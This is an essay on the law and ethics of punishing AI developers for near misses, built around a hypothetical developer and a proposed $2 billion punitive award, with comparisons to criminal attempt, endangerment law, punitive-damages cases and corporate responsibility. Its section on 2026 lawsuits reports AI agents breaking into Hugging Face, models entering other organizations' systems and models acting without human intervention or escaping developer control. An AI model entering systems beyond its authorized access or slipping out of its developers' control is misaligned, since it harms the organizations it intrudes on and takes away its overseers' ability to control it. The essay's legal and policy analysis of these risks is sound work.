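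The Code divides felonies, the more serious crimes, into three degrees. An attempt normally belongs to the same degree as the crime attempted, so someone who tries to commit a second-degree felony and fails faces the same ordinary maximum of ten years as someone who succeeds. The exception is first-degree felonies such as murder, which carries a maximum of life in prison. Attempted murder is a second-degree felony.

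The Hawaii State Legislature's *Grading of criminal attempt* (1972) gives attempts the same grade as the completed crime, except for murder, which the commentary attributes to murder having its own special sentence. Pennsylvania also gives attempts the same grade unless another provision sets a different one, according to FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 18 Pa.C.S.A. Crimes and Offenses § 905*. California generally gives a shorter prison term for an attempt than for the completed crime.

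Under the Code's rule, the chance of success makes little difference. A judge may lower the grade of the offense or dismiss the case only if the attempt was so unlikely to work that neither the act nor the person endangers the public. This exception might cover someone who tries to kill a neighbor by sticking pins in a doll. It probably would not cover someone who fires the revolver with 500 chambers and one bullet at the neighbor, intending to kill, so that person could get ten years for a 0.2% chance of killing one person.

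If a court treated Birch as the law treats attempts, Birch's penalty would be close to the penalty for causing the catastrophe. Weil divides the cost of the catastrophe by 500 because the risk was one in 500. His award is therefore more lenient than the law of attempts, so attempts look like a strong precedent for him.

But Birch did not attempt anything. Under the Code, a person attempts to cause a result only if they act in order to cause it or believe that their act will cause it. Birch did not want a catastrophe, and its own report put the chance of one at 0.2%. An attempt in English law also requires intent to commit the crime.

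Some people will see this as a technicality, since Birch's system may have been as dangerous as any would-be murderer. The Code's drafters considered that argument. The textbook section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* quotes their commentary, which describes earlier law as divided over whether to focus on the dangerousness of the conduct or of the person, as someone firmly disposed to commit a crime. The drafters chose the person. A gunman who misses is as likely to try again as one who hits, so their choice is a good reason to punish both severely, but not to punish Birch like a company that set out to cause a disaster. If they had chosen the conduct, attempts would be a much better precedent for Weil.

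The table shows what difference a death makes under the Code. The years are the ordinary maximum prison terms.

| State of mind | Someone dies | Nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose to kill | Murder: life | Attempted murder: 10 years |
| Recklessness showing extreme indifference to human life | Murder: life | No attempt, but possibly an endangerment offence |
| Other recklessness | Manslaughter: 10 years | No attempt, but possibly an endangerment offence |
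| Negligence | Negligent homicide: 5 years | No attempt |

Alder ignored the same report and its system caused the catastrophe, so Alder belongs in the second or third row of the "someone dies" column. Birch belongs in one of those rows too, but in the other column, and a prosecutor could not charge it with an attempt.

Under the Code, a person who commits one crime while failing at a different one can be convicted of both the finished crime and the attempt. So it would not be unusual to hold Birch responsible both for the illness it caused and for a separate harm it didn't cause, provided the second charge is justified in itself.

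The Code also excuses someone who completely and voluntarily gives up an attempt, but not someone who stops because the chance of getting caught has gone up. A rule for AI developers could do the same. If Birch had withdrawn its system on its own initiative before anyone fell ill, a court could reasonably waive the penalty for the risk, but not if Birch had withdrawn it only after hearing from the participants' lawyers.

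### Punishing recklessness that hurts nobody

Endangerment offences fit Birch better because they don't require a wish to cause harm. The Model Penal Code includes offences of recklessly endangering another person and of causing or risking a catastrophe, such as an explosion, a flood or a release of poison gas. Pennsylvania has its own version of the catastrophe offence, and under either version a person who recklessly creates the danger can be guilty even if the disaster never happens.

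These offences show that the law sometimes punishes mere risk. They are also a partial reply to Goldberg and Zipursky, who think that only criminal law punishes unfinished wrongs, because here criminal law punishes a danger that nobody intended. A legislature could add the release of a dangerous AI system to the list of catastrophes without inventing a new kind of crime.

The penalties are another matter. The Code's fines depend on the grade of the crime:

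| Grade | Maximum fine | Ordinary maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree felony | $10,000 | Life |
| Second-degree felony | $10,000 | 10 years |
| Third-degree felony | $5,000 | 5 years |
| Misdemeanor | $1,000 | 1 year |

Even if a legislature put risking a catastrophe in the highest grade, alongside murder, the standard fine would be $10,000. The Institute adopted that figure in 1962, and it would be roughly $100,000 in today's money. Weil's $2 billion is about 20,000 times the inflation-adjusted fine.

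A court can impose a higher fine in two situations. The first is when a statute specifically authorizes one, so the Code would allow a legislature to create a special penalty for AI. The second is when the offender profited, in which case the fine can be twice the gain. Under this rule, Birch could be fined $2 billion only if it had made at least $1 billion from deploying its system.

A fine of twice the gain is easier to calculate than one based on the size of the catastrophe, because a court can usually find out what a company earned. It also removes the motive for the crime, as long as at least half of all offenders have to pay. But if only one dangerous deployment in ten leads to a near miss and a fine, the average fine is a fifth of the gain, and a developer that cares only about money will go ahead. The fine would need to be ten times the gain, which would still be easier to calculate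 than 0.2% of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

Comparing fines alone is a little unfair, because criminal codes rely on prison for serious offences, and a severe punishment like ten years in prison can't be converted into dollars. But prison terms don't grow in proportion to harm either. One murder already carries the maximum of life, and a murderer who kills 1,000 people cannot serve 1,000 times as long. Criminal law ranks crimes by seriousness and gives each rank a range of penalties. A legislature that followed this pattern would decide whether risking a catastrophe is worse than manslaughter or less bad than arson, and would choose a range to match instead of multiplying a penalty by the amount of harm.

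This difference explains why Weil's award looks so strange beside the Code. A retributivist who ranks wrongs can say that Birch did something very serious, worse than what nearly any other company has done, without having any reason to say it was 200 times as serious as the harm to the participants. That figure comes from treating the penalty as the cost of the risk, as Shavell and other economists do.

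The Code also allows a court to dissolve a company by revoking its charter, a sanction similar to the largest possible award. The court can do this only if the board or a senior manager acting for the company purposely engaged in a persistent course of criminal conduct, and the public interest requires dissolution to prevent more of it. One reckless release would not be enough. Yet if near misses were so rare that deterrence required an award of $100 billion, Birch would lose everything it owns without proof of purpose or persistence. A legislature that does not allow dissolution for a single reckless act should hesitate to let a jury bankrupt a company on the same grounds.

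### Fining companies for danger

Weil told AXRP that the law usually handles uninsurable risks by setting rules for what companies must do, and that those rules often displace tort claims. His main example was nuclear power. Safety regulation is therefore the natural place to look for penalties on companies that came close to disaster.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their work, as far as is reasonably practicable. Breaking that duty is a crime even if nobody is hurt. The Science Museum in London was convicted under the Act because bacteria that can cause legionnaires' disease were found in its cooling system. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to prove only a risk to the public, not that anyone had inhaled the bacteria.

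In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The lining held and no disaster followed, but the plant's operator still paid penalties. American hazardous waste law also makes it a crime, called "knowing endangerment", to handle waste illegally while knowing that this puts someone else in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

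After these examples, Birch could not complain that companies are punished only for the harm they do. But the examples don't all support punishing the same conduct. The museum's employers had a duty that applied whether or not they had noticed the danger. This is close to the strict liability Weil wants, although they could have defended themselves by showing that they had done everything reasonably practicable. The waste offence applies only to those who know they are putting someone in imminent danger, so a developer that knew of a 0.2% risk would probably fall outside it.

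The British sentencing guideline for these offences comes closest to Weil's method because it also treats the risk itself as a measure of the offence's gravity. Judges in England and Wales look at how serious the harm could have been and how likely it was, so a small chance of death can count as heavily as a larger chance of a lesser injury. They then take account of the company's turnover. But the judge places the risk in one of a few broad categories, so an error in estimating the probability matters only if it moves the case to another category. Under Weil's formula, if a jury in Birch's case puts the risk at 2% instead of 0.2%, its award goes up tenfold.

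AI laws do not base their maximum fines on the size of the potential catastrophe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cap fines at fixed dollar amounts. The European Union's AI Act sets its highest fines partly as a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover, so they could exceed $2 billion for a large enough company.

Each of these laws ties the severity of the penalty to something different:

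| Law | What mainly determines the size of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Grade of the crime, or twice the gain |
| British health and safety law | Fault, harm risked, its likelihood and turnover |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The breach, up to a limit in dollars |
| EU AI Act | Type of breach and worldwide turnover |
| Weil's proposal | Probability of the catastrophe × its cost |

Defenders of the $2 billion penalty have a good answer to the low fines in ordinary safety law. A museum whose cooling system makes visitors ill will have to compensate them, so museums have a reason to be careful beyond the fine for creating the danger. Nobody can count on a lawsuit after an AI catastrophe, so the penalty for the danger has to provide more of the deterrence. This justifies a much larger penalty than a museum would pay, but it doesn't show that a developer deserves more punishment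 than a museum that took an equally unreasonable risk with people's lives.

Nuclear power is a harder comparison for Weil because a reactor accident could also cost far more than its operator owns, so the same argument applies. Legislators responded to that risk with detailed safety rules and supervision, and Weil acknowledges this. He replies that nobody yet knows which rules would make an AI system safe, while engineers know what a reactor's lid should look like. If that is the reason for a different kind of penalty, the case for that penalty should weaken as knowledge about AI safety improves.

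### Potential harm in punitive damages

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp* (1993) is at least a partial precedent for Weil's calculation in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, so he concedes more than he has to when he writes that the calculation has "no precedent".

TXO, an oil and gas company, wanted to drill on about 1,000 acres in West Virginia, and in 1985 it agreed to pay Alliance 22% of the revenue for the rights. It then looked for a way to pay less, and its lawyers found a 1958 deed that had transferred the right to mine coal on the land but plainly kept back the oil and gas. TXO paid $6,000 for whatever interest a coal company might have in the land, though that company had no claim to the oil and gas. It also tried to persuade an earlier buyer of the coal rights to sign a false statement. TXO used the worthless claim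 to press Alliance for a lower royalty, and sued when Alliance refused.

The scheme failed. Alliance lost only the $19,000 it had spent defending itself, but the jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for himself and two other justices, thought the comparison with $19,000 misleading and instead compared the award with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. Alliance's lawyers put its share of the expected revenue at between $5 million and $8.3 million. Stevens was willing to assume that they had exaggerated, and said the award would be acceptable even if the potential loss was only $1 million.

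At first sight this helps Weil a great deal. The clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation, a smaller multiple than TXO's, though larger than one that the Court later struck down:

| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages | Multiple | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 | Upheld |
| *BMW v. Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 | Struck down |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 | Struck down |
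| Clinical trial | $10 million | $2 billion | 200 | Hypothetical |

Potential harm is one reason TXO lost and BMW won, even though the punitive damages in both cases were nearly the same multiple of the actual damages. Alliance could have lost millions, whereas a repainted BMW would never have cost Ira Gore much more than the $4,000 he had already lost. The trial participants resemble Alliance in that the outcome could have been far worse.

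But Stevens counted harm that TXO was trying to cause, referring to the intended victim and to what would have happened if the "wrongful plan" had succeeded. *TXO* is therefore like an attempt case, and has the same weakness as a precedent for Birch. The potential loss in *TXO* was also Alliance's own, while nearly all of the $1 trillion would fall on people who are not in court. Stevens did allow a jury to consider other victims, but he meant people who might suffer if nobody deterred similar future behavior.

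The justices did not agree on the reasoning, either. Anthony Kennedy voted to uphold the award because the evidence of deliberate wrongdoing made it likely that the jury wanted to punish and deter TXO rather than acting out of prejudice. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas thought the Constitution did not limit the size of such awards as long as the procedure was fair. Three justices dissented. Counting potential harm also has support outside Stevens's opinion. In 1991 the Court had approved an Alabama standard that compared punitive damages with the harm *likely* to result as well as the harm that did.

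An example that Stevens borrowed from the West Virginia court is more useful to Weil than the case itself. A man fires a gun wildly into a crowd, and by sheer chance the only damage is to a $10 pair of glasses. The court would let a jury award the owner $10 in compensation and thousands of dollars in punitive damages. The man may not have wanted to hit anyone, and he endangered many people besides the owner. He is reckless in the same way as a developer that ignores its own report. In reviewing recent awards, the same court also identified a group of "really stupid defendants" who did little harm but could have done a great deal, though two of its judges disliked the label.

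The amount in the example matters as much as the principle. If the shots had only a 1% chance of killing one person, the expected harm at $10 million a life would be $100,000, and firing into a crowd is surely more dangerous than that. The judges suggested an award in the thousands. They were illustrating a point and probably did not calculate, but their instinct was to raise the award well beyond $10 because of the danger, not to charge the man the full expected cost of what might have happened.

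Stevens's approach is also flawed because it compares the award with the whole loss Alliance would have suffered, with no deduction for the chance that the scheme would fail. That is reasonable for a deliberate fraud, since TXO was doing its best to succeed, but it would be absurd for an unintended disaster. Almost any careless act could have killed hundreds of people if enough else had gone wrong, so a careless developer's potential harm would be the worst outcome a lawyer could persuade a jury was possible. Against a potential harm of $1 trillion, even a $100 billion award would look modest. If courts are going to count unintended catastrophes at all, they need something like Weil's method, which multiplies the harm by its probability.

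Weil's proposal therefore has a precedent for considering harm that did not happen, but none for the way he calculates the award. After the trial in *TXO*, the judges used the potential loss to check that the jury's award was not outrageous. They did not tell the jury to calculate the award from it. The judges also considered TXO's wealth in this check. An expert had estimated that the company was worth between $2.2 billion and $2.5 billion, so the award took less than 0.5% of its value. The $2 billion award would take 2% of a company worth $100 billion, and the $20 billion version would take 20%.

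A developer that took every precaution could cite an older case in its defense. In 1915 the Court set aside penalties of $6,300 against a telephone company that had cut off customers who paid late, under a rule it had adopted in good faith. Stevens's opinion quotes the Court's reasons, which included that the company had not acted recklessly or done wrong intentionally. Although the sum was small, the Court called the penalties "plainly arbitrary and oppressive".

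### What a court could take from the comparison

*TXO* gives the trial participants a stronger claim than the one Weil makes for them, because they could ask the jury to count the harm they themselves narrowly escaped. The system coerced them into taking a risky drug that might have killed some of them. If the evidence showed that ten deaths had been a realistic outcome, the potential harm at $10 million a life would be $100 million, and an award of that size would be ten times the compensation. A court would have to extend the case a little, since Birch's system did not intend the deaths as TXO intended Alliance's loss, but the people suing would be the people who had been at risk.

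The award rises from $100 million to $2 billion only if the court adds the danger to everyone else and charges its full expected cost. Endangerment offences and safety laws show that a legislature can fairly punish that danger, and the British guideline shows that it can make the penalty heavier when the harm risked is worse. Weil's award goes further than any of them by making the penalty grow in exact proportion to the catastrophe. Without a precedent for that, the only argument for the last $1.9 billion is that nothing less will make developers careful. A legislature that accepts this argument should also accept that it is charging Birch more than the law's usual scale of wrongdoing would support.

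## Justifying the punishment of one developer for an industry's risk

Birch can also object that a court treats equals unequally if it punishes only Birch. Suppose Birch and three rivals each ignored an internal report of a 0.2% risk, and each then had a near miss that made 100 people ill. Only Birch's victims sue, so Birch pays $2.01 billion and its rivals pay nothing. Cedar escaped punishment because its system happened to hurt nobody, but these three rivals did what Birch did, with the same results.

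### Several developers, one defendant

One developer could easily have been punished for an industry's risk in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside organizations' systems during security tests, and Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered other organizations' systems. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), several developers were reportedly investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cases in which models had acted without human intervention.

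Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. The state is suing five OpenAI companies and Altman personally for damages, a court order and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT, which it says gave information to school shooters and advice on self-harm. In September, the state asked the judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

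OpenAI answered that it had paused training of its most capable models and wanted to work with the states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes further suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts.

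OpenAI's answer is weak against the claims about what ChatGPT told particular users, because a company can't excuse its own advice by pointing to its competitors. Florida has also pursued companies other than OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that it sued the messaging platform Discord and asked a court to restrict children's access to Meta's platforms. OpenAI's answer is stronger against the request to stop new models, since other companies' models had also got out of control. Florida would need evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were worse than its competitors', or some other good reason to start with OpenAI.

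Four nonprofit groups avoided this problem on 12 November by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the groups call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. By the following day, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response from any defendant.

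### Whether other people's escape changes what someone deserves

Philosophers argued about this in the 1980s in the context of the death penalty. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down death sentences partly because juries seemed to pick a few murderers for execution almost at random. The states rewrote their laws, but critics thought the choice was still arbitrary.

Ernest van den Haag, who defended the death penalty, replied that guilt is personal. If a murderer deserves to die, he deserves it no less because another murderer got away. On this view, the injustice is that the other murderer escaped, and the remedy is to punish more of the guilty. Stephen Nathanson disagreed in "Does It Matter If the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?" (1985). He argued that a court can treat someone unjustly even if the punishment is no worse than he deserves, because it also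 needs a defensible reason for punishing him and sparing others who deserve the same.

Suppose ten students copy an essay and their teacher fails only the one she dislikes. He didn't deserve to pass, but he can surely complain that she singled him out because she dislikes him, so Nathanson seems to be right. He would have no such complaint if she had failed him because his was the only copied essay she noticed. American law on selective prosecution draws a similar line. In *Oyler v. Boles* (1962), the Supreme Court accepted that prosecutors may enforce a law selectively, but not on an unjustifiable basis such as race or religion.

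Birch's victims sued because they were ill and could prove who had made them ill, which is a good reason. An injured person has no duty to sue everyone who did the same thing to somebody else, so the objection doesn't apply to the $10 million in compensation. But the court imposes the $2 billion on the public's behalf, and the public should treat wrongdoers alike. If an attorney general sued Birch because its chief executive had criticized the governor, Birch could make Nathanson's complaint even if it deserved to pay the full amount.

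Van den Haag's argument also supports punishing Birch only as much as Birch deserves, so it cannot justify the $20 billion version of the award. If guilt is personal, Birch shouldn't pay for the developers who escaped punishment.

Van den Haag also pointed out that every punishment falls unevenly. Police never catch all the thieves, but nobody concludes that theft should go unpunished. A defender of Nathanson can reply that society needs some punishments, even if they are enforced imperfectly, but can do without the most extreme ones. This suggests that uneven enforcement against developers is tolerable when the penalty is an ordinary fine, but much more worrying when one company of four might lose everything it owns.

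### The rival who would have done it anyway

Birch may say that its release made no difference because another company would have taken the same risk. We have seen that a developer can defend a release that keeps out a more dangerous rival. Birch's claim is weaker, since it requires only that the rival be just as dangerous.

Suppose five developers each release a system with an independent 0.2% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 1%. If each developer could excuse itself on the grounds that another company would have taken its place, nobody would be to blame for any of that 1%.

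Courts have rejected a similar excuse, that the harm would have happened anyway. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire started by a locomotive merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court still held the railway liable.

Bernard Williams gave a harder example in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. That doesn't show that George would be wrong to accept. He might do some good by working slowly, but he could claim credit for that only if he worked more slowly than the other chemist would have. Similarly, a developer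 that says it is better than its replacement has to show what it did differently, and it can't do that if it skipped the same test as everyone else.

The excuse therefore does little to reduce what Birch deserves, but it weakens the deterrence argument for punishing Birch alone. If Birch withdraws its system and a rival with a 0.2% risk takes over its customers, the danger to the public stays the same. A rule that charges both companies gives both a reason to run the test.

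### Blaming the race

Developers can also argue that the danger comes from the race between them. In July 2026, AP reports, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement is some evidence of that pressure, since the signatories were making an admission about their own employers.

But competition is an old excuse, and courts have tended to reject it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had heard the weather forecast on working radios. The owners pointed out that few tug companies supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand answered that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

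The nonprofits make a similar argument against AI developers. According to Common Dreams, they object that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

Developers have a better excuse than tug owners, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and companies that slow down together risk an antitrust suit. The subscribers who brought such a suit in September say they object to an agreement to slow down, not to any company slowing down by itself. The case was still in its early stages in late October, when the subscribers were opposing SpaceXAI's attempt to move its part to arbitration (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The threat of such suits is no defense for Birch, which could have bought a $50 million test without consulting anyone.

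Birch may also have made the race worse. Suppose it released its system two months early, and two rivals responded by skipping tests that would have cut their own risks from 0.2% to 0.1%. The public then faces an extra 0.2 percentage points of risk, as much as Birch's own system created. I don't think a court should punish Birch for this extra risk, because the rivals chose to skip the tests, and if the court later punished them too, it would be punishing the same risk twice. But a company that helped create the pressure to race has a weak claim to a lighter punishment because of that pressure.

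A very large award against one company could speed up the AI race. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing a ruinous judgment may gamble on riskier projects in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has little left to lose if they go wrong.

### Dividing the bill by market share

If the whole industry created the danger, a court might try to divide the penalty among its members. The best-known American precedent for dividing liability this way is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage that caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. About 200 companies had made DES, and by the time Sindell developed a tumour, nobody could tell which company's pills her mother had taken. The usual rule that a claimant must show which defendant caused her injury would have defeated her claim.

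The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay her damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills in question. A company that had sold 30% of the drug had probably caused about 30% of the injuries, so over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had done.

The method fits AI developers badly. In *Sindell* the injury was real and only the culprit was uncertain, whereas everyone knows whose system made Birch's trial participants ill, and nobody caused the catastrophe. DES was also much the same drug whoever made it, so sales were a fair measure of danger. AI systems can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Suppose that three developers' risks add up to $8 billion in expected harm:

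| Developer | Market share | Risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Expected harm | Bill by market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful market leader | 50% | 0.1% | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Average competitor | 30% | 0.2% | $2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Reckless newcomer | 20% | 0.5% | $5 billion | $1.6 billion |

The most dangerous company gets the smallest bill and has too little reason to reduce its risk. If the newcomer halved its risk, expected harm would fall by $2.5 billion but its bill would fall by only $500 million, so it would refuse a precaution that cost $1 billion. A company that used a dangerous model only internally would have no market share and would pay nothing.

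A court could instead divide the punishment according to the risk each developer created, but it would then be punishing each developer for its own conduct, which needs no theory of shared responsibility. Market share is an even worse basis for punishment than for compensation. In *Magallanes v. Superior Court* (1985), a California appeal court refused to allow punitive damages in a DES case that relied on *Sindell*. Compensation makes a company pay its share of a real loss that somebody has to bear, whereas punitive damages might punish it for pills that another company sold.

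### Punishing the company that reported the danger

Singling out one developer is most objectionable when the developer punished was the most open. Liability can discourage disclosure, as Ramakrishnan points out, and a developer that doesn't investigate its incidents may never be sued over them.

He adds that a developer can keep records of how people use a model if it runs the model on its own computers. If it publishes the weights instead, victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. Running the model itself, the safer form of release, can therefore make a developer easier to sue. Makers of drugs and cars are also tempted to avoid bad news, but regulators can force them to test and report.

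A developer could be strongly tempted to hide a near miss. Suppose claimants have a 50% chance of winning if the developer reports the near miss and a 5% chance if it hides it. With an award of $2 billion, reporting costs the developer $1 billion on average and hiding costs $100 million. The more honest of two equally reckless companies can then expect to pay ten times as much. Unlike a lottery, this system consistently penalizes honest reporting, which the public wants to encourage. Van den Haag could still say that the honest company deserves to pay the $2 billion, but he would also want the law to catch the other one.

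### Treating competitors alike

A joint suit such as the nonprofits' brings the main competitors before one judge, who can compare them and issue one order that covers them all. But Birch's trial participants could not sue its rivals, whose systems never harmed them, so joint suits over shared danger have to come from public authorities or from groups that a statute allows to sue. Adding claimants isn't enough either, since eight attorneys general suing OpenAI put more pressure on one company without changing anything for its competitors.

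A joint suit can also treat companies alike when their conduct differs. If a judge froze development at five companies because two of them had poor safeguards, the other three could complain that they were being punished for somebody else's conduct. An order that let each company resume once it met the same safety standard would be fairer.

Uniform fines deal with selection more directly, because a public authority can apply them to every company that breaks the same duty. The amount should still vary with company size, since a flat $100 million fine would take a tenth of a company worth $1 billion and a thousandth of one worth $100 billion. The authority also has to audit every large developer for unreported violations, or it too will end up fining mainly the companies that are open about theirs.

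Giving credit for disclosure would reduce that bias. In American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The authorities may still record the violation. A rule for AI developers could likewise reduce punitive damages for a company that promptly reported a near miss, without reducing the victims' compensation.

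The difficulty is how large the credit must be. In the example above, the court would have to cut the award against the honest company from $2 billion to $200 million to make reporting as cheap as hiding, and at that level neither company has much reason to be careful. Raising the award for hiding to $20 billion would also make the two choices equally expensive, but few companies could pay it. A legislature could combine the two approaches by setting the award at $1 billion for a near miss the developer reported and $10 billion for one it hid, so that either choice would cost $500 million on average. A retributivist could accept a higher penalty for hiding a near miss, because concealment is a further wrong, but might doubt that it makes the conduct ten times worse.

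Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages of this kind. A developer that lost a suit over an injury would pay more if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. It would also pay more if it had not hired competent independent evaluators to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, he would consider penalizing a developer, and holding its directors personally liable, if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable competitor used and that might have prevented the harm.

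That last idea would help a court judge Birch's complaint by showing whether the companies really are equals. If a rival ran the $50 million test and Birch didn't, they did not take the same risk in the same way, and Birch can't object to being treated differently. A legislature would have to extend the rule to near misses, since Ramakrishnan proposes it only for catastrophic harm that has occurred. Companies might also become slower to adopt precautions that their competitors could then be punished for lacking, if they expected their competitors to hold back too.

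Ramakrishnan doubts that any such changes would fully remove the reluctance to investigate. He wants the law to act before anyone gets hurt, by requiring developers to study their risks and giving independent parties the power to check that they do. A company that reported its risks would then no longer be singled out, because every developer would have to report.

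## Judging whether a company can deserve punishment

Birch is a company, but the objections so far have treated it like a person who read a report, ignored it and took a risk. Retributivists worked out their theory of desert for people. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) quotes Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century English judge who thought it absurd to look for a conscience in a company with "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked".

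Weil does not need to settle whether a company can deserve punishment, because a company that fears a $2 billion award will be more careful either way. A court that thinks punishment must be deserved does need to settle it. If no company can deserve punishment, the court may still compensate the participants and punish individuals, but it cannot impose the $2 billion award on anyone.

### How a company might decide for itself

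The philosopher Peter French gave the best-known argument for corporate responsibility in 1979. It relies on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, roughly its lines of authority and its rules about which decisions count as the company's own. When an engineer at Birch deploys the system, the deployment is her act, but it is also Birch's if she got the approvals that Birch's rules require. According to Hasnas (2012), French thought such an act is done for the corporation's own reasons and concluded that corporations are "full-fledged moral persons" with the usual rights and duties.

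That seems too strong, since hardly anyone thinks that winding up a bankrupt company is like killing somebody. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defends a more modest view, developed with Philip Pettit, that companies can bear responsibility but do not matter morally for their own sake, because they have no conscious experience. On his account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can judge right and wrong and act on those judgments, has or could reasonably get the information it needs to assess its choice, and controls that choice.

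Birch had the information in its own report. It also had control, because it could have paid $50 million for an outside test and waited. Whether it could act on moral judgments depends on how it was organized. If its safety staff could raise an objection and delay a release, Birch probably meets List's first condition. A company that publishes ethical principles but lets nobody act on them may not meet it. It would be perverse if a company could escape blame by being badly organized, and List suggests that the state should refuse a licence to any powerful group that cannot show it has the right procedures. A legislature could require AI developers to show this before they release anything.

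List's strongest evidence that a group can decide something for itself is a puzzle about voting, which he illustrates with a court of three judges. A board of directors can produce the same result. Suppose Birch's rules allow a release only if the system obeys its overseers, the company can shut it down quickly, and the benefits justify the remaining risk. The three directors vote on each condition:

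| | Obeys its overseers? | Can be shut down quickly? | Benefits justify the risk? | Should Birch release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every condition wins two votes to one, so under its rules Birch releases a system that all three directors think it should keep back. If the directors voted directly on the release, they would stop it, but Birch would then be refusing the release while officially holding that every condition for it was met. List points out that any group that takes majority votes on several connected questions cannot always stay consistent if it follows the majority on all of them.

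Each director can truthfully say that she opposed the release, which gives some support to List's claim that a group's responsibility does not always divide among its members. But the directors are hardly innocent, since any of them could have noticed the result and asked the others to reconsider. Boards also rarely decide this way. If Birch's chief executive read the report and overruled the safety team, it is clear who decided.

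Companies more often go wrong because nobody connects what different employees know. List retells Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the operator extremely sloppy at every level, yet nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. An AI developer could fail similarly if a tester recorded the 0.2% figure and a manager signed the release without opening the report.

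List warns that such a gap does not prove that the company is to blame. If pedestrians in a town centre happen to move in a way that causes a stampede, people get hurt and nobody is responsible, so a company must meet his conditions before anyone can blame it for what its members did not individually do. American courts have sometimes added up what different employees know, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where an appeal court approved a jury instruction that a bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. This makes a company's knowledge easier to prove, but recklessness requires conscious disregard, and nobody in the case of the unread report was conscious of both the danger and the release. A retributivist could call that company negligent for letting reports go unread, but on Markel's view it would then owe no punitive damages.

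### The view that only people act

Opponents regard talk of a company's decisions as shorthand for what people do. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, traces the argument for a separate corporate agent to the fallacy of division, which assumes that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. If four movers carry a piano, none of them carries it alone, but it doesn't follow that a fifth thing carries it. Similarly, the release may be only what Birch's people did together, even if it was no one person's act.

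List agrees about the movers, because they share a plan and each wants the piano to get upstairs, but in the voting example nobody wanted the release. He compares the members of a group to parts of a brain, which contribute to a person's action without being the ones who act. The comparison only partly supports him, because a director can refuse to go along and a part of a brain can't. So even if Birch acted, the people who could have stopped it may also be to blame, as List accepts. The dispute is still open. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals come to act together, and asks in her subtitle whether groups really exist.

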